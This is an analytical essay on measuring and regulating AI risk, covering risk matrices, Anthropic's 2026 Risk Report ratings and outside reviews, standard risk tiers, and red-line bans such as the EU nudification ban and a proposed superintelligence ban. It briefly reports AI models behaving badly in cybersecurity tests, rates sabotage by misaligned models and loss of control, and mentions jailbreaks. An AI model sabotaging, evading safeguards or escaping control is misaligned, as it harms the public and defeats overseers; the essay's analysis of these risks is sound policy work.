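Suppose a regulator numbers its probability and severity levels from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two numbers to score each risk. An attack on a power grid has a probability of 2 and a severity of 4, so it scores 8. A wave of online fraud has 3 for each, so it scores 9 and ranks first. The regulator then renumbers the severity levels as 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10. The levels keep their order and the risks haven't changed, but the grid attack now scores 12 and ranks above the fraud, which still scores 9.

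The numbers show only the order of the tiers, so multiplying them can't show how much riskier one event is than another. Wolters Kluwer found the same mistake in safety guidance from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority. The scores imply that a "remote" and "hazardous" event is twice as risky as an "improbable" and "major" one, but an airline would have no way to check that ratio.

### When a matrix does worse than chance

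An organisation can avoid multiplying by giving each cell of the grid a colour or label directly. Even so, the risk analyst Tony Cox found in 2008 that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. One reason is that very different risks can get the same rating, which he called range compression. If the top severity level starts at $1 billion, a $1 billion loss and a $100 billion loss are both assigned to that level.

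A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a matrix has two levels for probability and two for damage, where a yearly probability above 50% is high and damage above $5 billion is high. A risk is "medium" if only one is high and "low" if neither is.

| Risk | Chance per year | Damage | Rating | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | $1.5 billion | Medium | $0.9 billion |
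| B | 40% | $3.5 billion | Low | $1.4 billion |
| C | 15% | $6 billion | Medium | $0.9 billion |

Risk B has the largest expected loss and the lowest rating. In this table, damage rises by $1 billion for every 10 percentage points that probability falls. Among risks that fit this relationship, every "low" risk has a larger expected loss than every "medium" one, so an official would set priorities better at random than by these ratings.

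Cox used a formula of this kind to prove that matrices can be worse than useless. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through his proof, explains that ranking errors can occur even when probability and severity are unrelated, but the danger is greater when one falls as the other rises. AI risks often have this pattern. For example, the invented developer's attack on hospital computers is much likelier than its biological event but would kill far fewer people. A matrix may still rank AI risks correctly, depending on where its boundaries lie.

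Matrices remain popular for understandable reasons. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) is highly critical of them but acknowledges that they are simple to use, that their traffic-light colours seem intuitive, and that people favour them when they have little or no data. Better design can help a little, but people still make many mistakes. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes a test in which members of the public had to decide which of two risks was worse according to the numbers. They got 11 of 18 questions right with a redesigned grid, whose cells grow larger as the risk increases. The British government used that shape in its 2020 National Risk Register.

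The best defence of tiers is that they help with communication and triage. An official with 500 incident reports has to choose which to read first, and a rough label takes a minute to assign. A mistake does little harm if somebody later checks the numbers. A risk in a higher tier for both probability and severity is also the larger risk, whatever numbers are assigned to the tiers. But people mostly argue about pairs in which one risk is more likely and the other is more severe, and the labels can't be used to rank those. Tiers are therefore a poor basis for deciding how much a developer must spend or pay.

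### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic says its Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but most of their conclusions are in words. The February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under Anthropic's rewritten policy, rated four threats: sabotage by AI models, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and new ones. The August report combined known and new weapons into one threat model.

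| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or other misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Known weapons: very low but not negligible. New weapons: low, with substantial uncertainty | Low but not negligible |

For each threat, Anthropic describes how its models could contribute to a catastrophe, what the models can do and which safeguards are in place. It then judges the marginal risk, which is how much its models add to the risk from other developers' models, and the absolute risk, which is the risk the world would face if every developer had models and practices like its own.

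The February report ends its summary by calling the risk low for every priority threat, although the table above it rates three of the four "very low". It concludes that Anthropic's work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because it keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things. The August report reaches the same conclusion. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) lists the benefits Anthropic cites, including the delayed release of a powerful model, support for safety laws and openness about the company's own failures. He replies that Anthropic obviously can't be objective about this. The label "low" doesn't help either, because it doesn't measure the risk in a way that can be compared with those benefits.

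### Why the ratings rose

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating after incidents in which AI models behaved badly during cybersecurity tests. It wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a "very low" rating, but that it was now less certain of them. The report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, that calls the decision "genuinely contested inside the company", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

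The rating for weapons changed because Anthropic found a gap in its safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic used a model to search the exchanges, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most of these came from the company's own teams or from safety tests. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still decided that its models' risk in February had been "low" rather than "very low", partly because a gap of that size made undiscovered gaps more likely.

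Anthropic became less sure of its assessment for automated research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company's most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models, and that it was not slowing development broadly.

A scale of severity tiers has few steps, so risk can grow without a change of label. In April, Anthropic rated the risk of autonomous harm from a new model, Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Readers could tell that the risk had risen, but not by how much. Two months later, Anthropic (2026) corrected a model's safety document because alignment risk was "low" in the summary but "very low" in the body. Neither word was tied to a number, so readers had to rely on the company to learn which was wrong.

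### Do two "low" ratings mean the same thing?

As thezvi points out, no strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". He would lean towards "medium" for misalignment, but it is hard to tell whether he and Anthropic disagree about the danger or only about the word.

Anthropic also seems to treat uncertainty in two ways. In February it called the risk from new weapons "low" and mentioned the substantial uncertainty separately. In August it counted uncertainty as a reason for a higher misalignment rating. The August approach is right if the tiers are meant to reflect expected harm. Suppose the company's arguments imply a 1-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, but there is a 10% chance that they are wrong and the real figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in 10,000, or 100 times what the arguments alone imply. Under the August approach, "low" might not have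 been the right label for new weapons in February.

The August report gives some numbers for biological weapons. By thezvi's account, Anthropic says that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. For new weapons, it has in mind a catastrophe at least ten times as damaging and treats 0.2% a year as a high estimate of its probability. At that probability, the expected damage would be at least twice that of the COVID-19 example. This total covers everyone who might build such a weapon, not just the risk that Anthropic's models add. If the models raised the probability by a tenth, they would add tens of billions of dollars a year in expected damage. A reader can't tell from "low" whether Anthropic thinks its models add more or less than that.

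The misalignment rating rests on a formula whose inputs are mostly words:

risk = chance of misalignment × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic adds up three of these products, one each for misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August rates severe misalignment of the broad, unknown kind as "very unlikely", and safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe. Those words fit a 1% chance of misalignment and a 20% chance that safeguards fail, which puts the expected harm at 0.2% of the full catastrophe. They also fit chances of 5% and 45%, which put it at 2.25%, about 11 times as much.

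Severity labels can put a lower limit on a total risk, because the total can't be smaller than any of its parts. Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment deliberately built into a model as low. As thezvi notes, the total risk from misalignment must then be at least low, so "very low" isn't justified (unless Anthropic meant that label only for misalignment that arises by accident). The labels don't provide an upper limit, because several low risks might add up to a medium one and nobody can say how many it would take.

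A footnote in the February report contains a better comparison. Anthropic reasons that if sabotage by AI models made a global catastrophe 50% more likely, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half the expected harm from the catastrophe itself. This calculation doesn't require a value for a death, because both sides involve the same kind of catastrophe and its size cancels out. A regulator could use it to compare a biological risk with the risk from a misaligned model that makes epidemics more likely. It would not help compare an epidemic with people permanently losing control of AI, since those are different harms.

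The comparison also depends on which threats are on the list. Cyberattacks were not among the core threats in August, which thezvi found odd. He understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought the report should cover them anyway. Three low ratings are therefore weak evidence about the total risk from Anthropic's models.

### Checking a rating from outside

An outsider can test whether the evidence supports a label even if nobody has defined the label precisely. METR, the non-profit evaluator, did this for February's "very low" rating on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model. METR objected that the survey had too small a sample, answer options that were too coarse, and poor framing. It added that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated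 answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in any important field and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. Based on the February report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. A company can therefore support a correct rating with a weak argument, which is dangerous if it uses the same argument for its next model.

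For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR had much more access to private data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, even though the models might already have crossed the threshold for automated research. Both can be true because the threshold is an early warning, which should come before the risk is high. This is why a regulator shouldn't relax safeguards just because a rating is still "low".

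Reviewers do not always get that much access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

### Standard tiers for AI

If every company chooses its own labels, regulators can't compare companies or judge the risk from the whole industry. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard tiers to solve this, drawing on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Each tier would cover a range of expected harm and specify in advance which safeguards a developer must use. Developers would classify a system repeatedly, from before its main training until after its release.

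Where the data allow, Caputo and colleagues would define tiers by the probability of a stated amount of harm, such as lives lost or economic damage. They consider cyberattacks a promising place to start. Companies already report many incidents, and AI will probably cause small cyber losses before large ones, so analysts can correct their estimates as losses occur.

In their example, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while chances of 95% and 5% might both be unacceptable. If the tiers follow expected harm, these four judgements imply a rough exchange rate between the two harms. The limit on acceptable expected harm must lie between 85% and 95% of the minor harm. The serious harm must therefore be more than 17 times as bad as the minor one, because a 5% chance of it is over the limit, and less than 95 times as bad, because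 a 1% chance is within it.

Scales for incidents are simpler in one respect, because the harm has already happened and nobody has to estimate its probability. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents distinguishes only between incidents, which have caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) applies this distinction to news of Anthropic's August report. The distinction is useful for sorting news but doesn't show how bad an incident was. The five-level scale that Saeri and colleagues used in their expert survey is more informative because it gives thresholds in deaths and dollars.

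The nuclear industry's international event scale has seven levels, and each is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Even steps like these make some arithmetic possible. Suppose each step in severity means ten times as many deaths, from 10 at level 1 to 100,000 at level 5, and each step in probability means ten times the chance, from 1 in 100,000 at level 1 to 1 in 100 at level 4. A regulator can then add the two levels:

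| Event | Probability level | Severity level | Sum | Product | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 1-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths | 3 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 10 |
| 1-in-1,000 chance of 100 deaths | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 0.1 |

The sums rank the events correctly, and a difference of two means a hundredfold difference in expected deaths. Multiplying the levels is still wrong, because it gives different scores to two events with the same expected deaths.

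### Anchoring tiers to deaths and dollars

A regulator can recover more arithmetic by giving every tier a range:

| Tier | Expected deaths per year | Expected financial loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Up to 1 | Up to $10 million |
| Medium | More than 1, up to 100 | More than $10 million, up to $1 billion |
| High | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |

The regulator can now roughly add up risks within a column. Five low biological risks cause at most five expected deaths a year, so together they could be medium but not high. Three medium ones cause between three and 300. Outsiders can also dispute a developer's choice of tier, because each tier now stands for a range of deaths or financial losses.

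If the regulator requires the same safeguards for "medium" in both columns, the table brings back an exchange rate between deaths and dollars. Its boundaries equate one death with $10 million. The hypothetical developer's biological risk (ten expected deaths a year) and cyber risk ($100 million) are both medium. If the regulator divided the dollar boundaries by 20, equating one death with $500,000, the cyber risk would become high and the biological risk would stay medium. The rate applies only at the boundaries. Within the medium tier of the original table, 100 expected deaths and a loss of $11 million require the same safeguards.

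A regulator that doesn't want to set this rate should use different tier names for each domain, such as "biological 2" and "cyber 2", so that people don't mistake them for equal risks. It could give each tier its own range and decide separately which safeguards each requires. The regulator could still add up deaths within one domain and losses within the other. It would lose the single dashboard that makes tiers attractive to ministers and chief executives, but the comparison between domains on that dashboard was never reliable.

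Elections would need another approach. For harms that seem hard to express in numbers, such as damage to fundamental rights or to public information, Caputo and colleagues suggest tiers based on scenarios, with the full scenario at the top and partial versions below. The top tier for elections might be an AI-run campaign that changes the winner of a national vote, and a lower one might be false messages that keep some people from voting. Officials could rank these scenarios and prepare a response to each. But without tier boundaries in deaths or dollars, they couldn't compare a "high" election risk with a "high" cyber risk until somebody decided how bad a stolen election is.

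## When is a fixed red line better than a measured limit?

A legislature that can't agree on how bad a stolen election is can still ban the use of AI to steal one. Campaigners call such a ban a red line. It forbids an act or outcome whatever the expected benefit, whereas a measured limit allows a stated amount of risk, such as one expected death a year.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for an international agreement, distinguishes bans on how people use AI from bans on how AI systems behave. Politicians and campaigners also talk about outcomes that must never happen, such as humanity losing control of AI.

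| What the ban covers | Example | Who must comply | What an inspector has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A use | Nobody may use AI to score citizens on their social behaviour | Whoever uses the system | What somebody did and sometimes why |
| A behaviour | An AI system must never give detailed help with a biological weapon | The developer | How the system would answer any request, including ones nobody has tried |
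| An outcome | AI must never cause an epidemic | Everyone who might contribute | How likely the outcome is before it happens |

People can usually obey a ban on a use of AI by not using it that way, but developers have a harder time obeying a ban on how an AI system behaves. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, proposes that developers prove before release that their systems will not cross a line. It concedes that the developers of many current language models probably can't prove this. Nobody can reliably trace why these models give a particular answer, and people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safeguards.

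Ordinary testing can't provide the proof either. To be 95% confident that a model crosses a line less than once in a million requests, testers would need about three million random requests without a single crossing. At a billion requests a day, a model that only just met that standard would still cross the line about 1,000 times a day. Attackers also search for requests that work instead of sending random ones.

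The article takes nuclear power as its model, where operators must show that failure is extremely unlikely before they start a plant. This is sensible, but it turns the red line into a measured limit on the probability of crossing it. The limit needs no common loss scale because nobody has to compare one kind of crossing with another.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long faced a related choice between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, for example by setting a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour. If the law instead sets a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, a court decides afterwards whether somebody's speed was unreasonable.

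A rule usually takes more work to write than a standard, because lawmakers have to investigate the question in advance. But a standard takes more work to follow and enforce, because every driver, lawyer and judge has to figure out what it requires. Which one takes less work overall therefore depends heavily on how often the question comes up.

Suppose a detailed rule on safeguards for image generators costs €5 million to write and €10,000 to apply to each product, while a standard requiring "reasonable safeguards" costs €500,000 to write and €200,000 per product. For ten products, the standard is cheaper, at €2.5 million against €5.1 million. For 500 products, the rule is cheaper, at €10 million against about €100 million.

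Fixed rules can also ban too much or too little. A ban on all realistic nude images would stop doctors from using some medical simulations. A ban on apps advertised for undressing people would miss a general image generator that does the same thing. Lawmakers can reduce both errors by adding detail, but this makes the rule harder to write and understand.

A red line isn't always a rule in Kaplow's sense. "Never build an AI that could overthrow humanity" is absolute, but somebody still has to decide which systems it covers, so it works largely as a standard. A measured limit can also be a rule, as a speed limit is.

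GovAI's *From Principles to Rules* recommends that regulators of the most capable AI start with broad principles, supervise developers closely, and move towards specific rules over time. Its reasons are that the risks are poorly understood and that developers are best placed to invent better safety practices. This is a good argument against fixing the details of safeguards too early. It is a much weaker argument against banning something nobody should do, since a regulator can forbid social scoring without knowing the safest way to do it.

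A standard that courts interpret only after people act is poorly suited to a catastrophe that leaves no courts. For those risks, a regulator has to decide beforehand what is allowed, although it could review each model before release instead of banning them all.

### The European Union's bans

The AI Act's first prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. They include bans on social scoring, some kinds of manipulation and some uses of facial recognition.

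Several of these bans depend on the judgements that a red line is supposed to avoid. The ban on manipulative techniques applies only if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so an official has to judge both probability and severity. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding abducted people or preventing a terrorist attack. Legislators weighed benefits against harms in advance when they wrote those exceptions.

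A newer prohibition took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The prohibition, set out in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material.

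People who use an AI system break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making such material. Companies that supply a system break the ban if they intend the system to make the material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get it without significant technical changes, and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

That last condition reintroduces probability. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Suppose people try a million times a year to undress somebody with a general image generator. Safeguards that stop 99.9% of attempts let through 1,000 images, and those that stop 99.99% let through 100. The law doesn't specify which is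 sufficient, so this part of the rule is a standard.

Officials can at least test compliance with a fixed red line. National market surveillance authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor enforce the prohibitions (DLA Piper, 2025), and their staff could send an image generator thousands of requests and count the failures. Consent is harder to check because it doesn't show in the picture, so suppliers of tools intended for intimate images must provide a way to collect and demonstrate it.

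The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to the Swedish news report *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (Techkoll, 2026). Such guidelines can make the standard more predictable, but the Commission described its earlier ones on prohibited practices as non-binding, with the EU's Court of Justice having the final word.

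Nobody enforcing the ban has to decide how bad a fake nude image is, in euros or any other unit. Legislators settled that when they classed the material as sexual violence and decided that the ban justified some interference with free expression and business. A regulator setting a harm-based charge would have had to put a monetary value on the humiliation these images cause.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

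The Global Call asks governments to agree on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. It began in September 2025 with signatures from more than 200 prominent people. More than 300 people have now signed, including 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or the Turing Award.

The Call itself forbids nothing, and the campaign doesn't endorse a particular list. Its examples vary a lot in how much they leave to judgement:

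| Example from the campaign | What remains to be judged |
|---|---|
| No AI control over launching nuclear weapons | Whether an officer who has three minutes to approve an AI's advice is really deciding |
| No AI that passes as human without disclosure | Little, once officials have defined disclosure |
| No manipulation of large populations by AI more persuasive than human experts | How persuasive is too persuasive, and how large is large |
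| No uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | How likely the agents are to succeed, and how much disruption counts |

The nuclear line is the most promising, because the United States and China have already agreed on the principle. It is also among the hardest to verify, since neither country lets the other inspect its command systems. The line on persuasion would cover some of the harm to elections that a count of deaths or dollars misses.

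Officials at the United Nations have taken up parts of the idea. Stanciuc reported in September that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had called for internationally agreed red lines on AI (*UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Later that month, Global Times reported that Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" attempts at global control of AI (*World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

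With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not reached the agreement the campaign wanted. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop an international framework for AI risks within a year. That timetable would run until almost a year after the Call's deadline. The next day he was still asking governments to start negotiating a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, one of the Call's examples, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

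The campaign argues that red lines are the lowest common denominator on which rival states can agree. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from a Geneva security policy centre, offers some support for this. It finds that governments worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. But the measures it sees them converging on are thresholds for computing power, tests before release and prompt reporting of incidents, none of which is a ban. Governments may agree that an outcome would be terrible and still disagree about which activities to give up to prevent it.

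### A ban on superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI. The bill is not law, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that its level of support was unclear.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if somebody could easily modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate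 death penalty".

This red line bans an ability because it could lead to an unacceptable outcome. The first definition looks easier to apply because testers can compare a system with people, but the summary doesn't specify whether "human" means an average person or a leading expert, or how many domains count as a broad range. Under a loose reading, the ban could cover systems that people already use for programming, mathematics and medicine.

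The second definition is closer to the danger but much harder to test, because nobody can safely let a system try to overthrow a government. The agency would have to infer whether a system could do so from narrower abilities such as hacking and deception. Although the sponsors have settled the question of severity, the agency would still have to make a judgement about probability, by deciding whether a 1% chance of success made a system "capable enough" or whether the chance had to be 50%.

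The bill could also do more harm than the nudification ban if it covers too much. Banning a few harmless image products does little damage, but banning useful systems along with superintelligence could delay medical research and other benefits for years. The bill's supporters can reply that people could recover from the delay but not from losing control. This reply is strong if the probability of losing control is substantial, but judging that requires the kind of estimate that a red line was supposed to make unnecessary.

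### Can a ban be absolute when nothing is certain?

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised this problem for the view that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a bystander can save them only by shooting him. The bystander may shoot if the skier means to kill them, but not if the skier is innocent because he doesn't know they are there, and the bystander can't tell which is true.

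If any chance of innocence forbids shooting, the bystander can never shoot. By the same reasoning, no court could imprison anyone, because every conviction carries some risk of punishing an innocent person. Similarly, a ban on any AI that might contribute to an epidemic would rule out almost every useful model, because even a chatbot that explains basic biology has a tiny chance of helping a terrorist.

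Repairing the rule with a probability cut-off can permit two acts separately but forbid doing both. Suppose the bystander may shoot a skier who is at least 95% likely to be a murderer. Two skiers on separate slopes are each about to kill ten people, and each is independently 96% likely to be a murderer. The bystander may shoot either one. But the chance that both are guilty is only about 92%, so the rule forbids shooting both, which would carry about an 8% chance of killing at least one innocent person.

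The same thing happens if a legislature permits any AI model that adds no more than a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an epidemic. A thousand independent models at that limit would together add a yearly chance of almost 10%.

A defender of the cut-off could reply that two acts can each be permissible without being permissible together. This may be reasonable for two bystanders who each face one skier and don't know about each other, but it doesn't help a regulator who approves all thousand models and can see the total.

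The regulator could apply the cut-off to the total instead, but it would then have to divide the allowance among developers, as with the industry-wide limits discussed earlier. Otherwise the first developer could use all of it and leave nothing for a second developer whose model is ten times safer.

Another fix is to give the forbidden outcome a very large but finite weight and multiply it by the probability. Small risks then add up consistently, but the ban is no longer absolute, and the weight acts as a price. If $1 billion of benefits is just enough to justify a 1-in-10,000 chance of an epidemic, the epidemic's price is $10 trillion. An infinite weight would keep the ban absolute, but a one-in-a-billion chance would then count as much as a certainty.

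Some philosophers say people should choose whichever option is less likely to break an absolute duty. If the bystander also has an absolute duty to stop murderers, this rule justifies shooting once the skier is more likely guilty than innocent, so the 50% cut-off is not arbitrary. But a developer usually breaks no absolute duty by keeping a model off the market, so the same rule would forbid any release that carried the slightest risk of breaking one.

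None of these repairs makes an absolute ban on an outcome acceptable to a legislature. Bans on uses do better because people usually lose little by refraining. Someone who isn't sure whether a person consented to an intimate image can decide not to make it. But if the bystander refrains, ten people may die. A cut-off of zero is therefore reasonable for fake nude images but not for biology lessons.

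Courts still face uncertainty about what an accused person did or intended, and they convict some innocent people. That uncertainty affects how officials enforce the ban, but it doesn't prevent people from obeying it.

### What red lines do well

Fixed bans are most useful when someone will later have a strong reason to reconsider them, as a company does once it has built a valuable model. A company's own red line is weaker than a legal one because the company can rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

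A red line is also harder to bargain over, provided companies don't treat the penalty as the price of crossing it. Under the EU's ban, the maximum fine for large companies is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The owner of a nudification app with €1 million in turnover therefore risks a fine of at most €70,000 and might treat that as a cost of doing business. Criminal law or an order to withdraw the app would be a better deterrent.

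The lack of a price can also help governments agree. Suppose one country values a fair election at $1 billion and another at $1 trillion. They would struggle to agree on a charge for endangering elections, but both could sign a ban on using AI to impersonate candidates. They would still have to trust each other to enforce it, and the slow progress since the Global Call suggests that a lack of such trust is a larger obstacle than disagreement about values.

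### What red lines leave undecided

Bans on uses would not help the hypothetical developer choose which $40 million safeguard to buy. Its risks come from other people who break those bans by using its models to rob banks, make weapons or rig elections. The developer can obey every ban itself and still leave all three risks unchanged.

A legislature could go further and forbid the release of any model with more than a 0.75% yearly chance of corrupting a national election. The developer, whose model has a 1% chance, would then have to buy the election safeguard, which cuts it to 0.5%. This rule wouldn't require anyone to put a price on an election but, as with a capability threshold, the developer would gain nothing from cutting the chance further. The legislature would also need a good reason to choose 0.75% instead of 2%, which would depend on how bad a corrupted election is and what prevention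 costs.

Two red lines can also conflict, usually when one of them requires somebody to prevent an outcome. A government that has promised never to allow an AI-assisted epidemic and never to use AI for mass surveillance may find that its best chance of catching a terrorist planning one is to have AI read everyone's messages. Two bans on uses rarely conflict, because people can obey both by doing neither thing.

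The government could rank the red lines in advance, which requires an order but no common unit. But if preventing epidemics always came first, even a one-in-a-billion reduction in the chance of an epidemic would justify reading everyone's messages. To avoid that, the government would have to decide how large a reduction was worth the loss of privacy, which means setting an exchange rate between the two.
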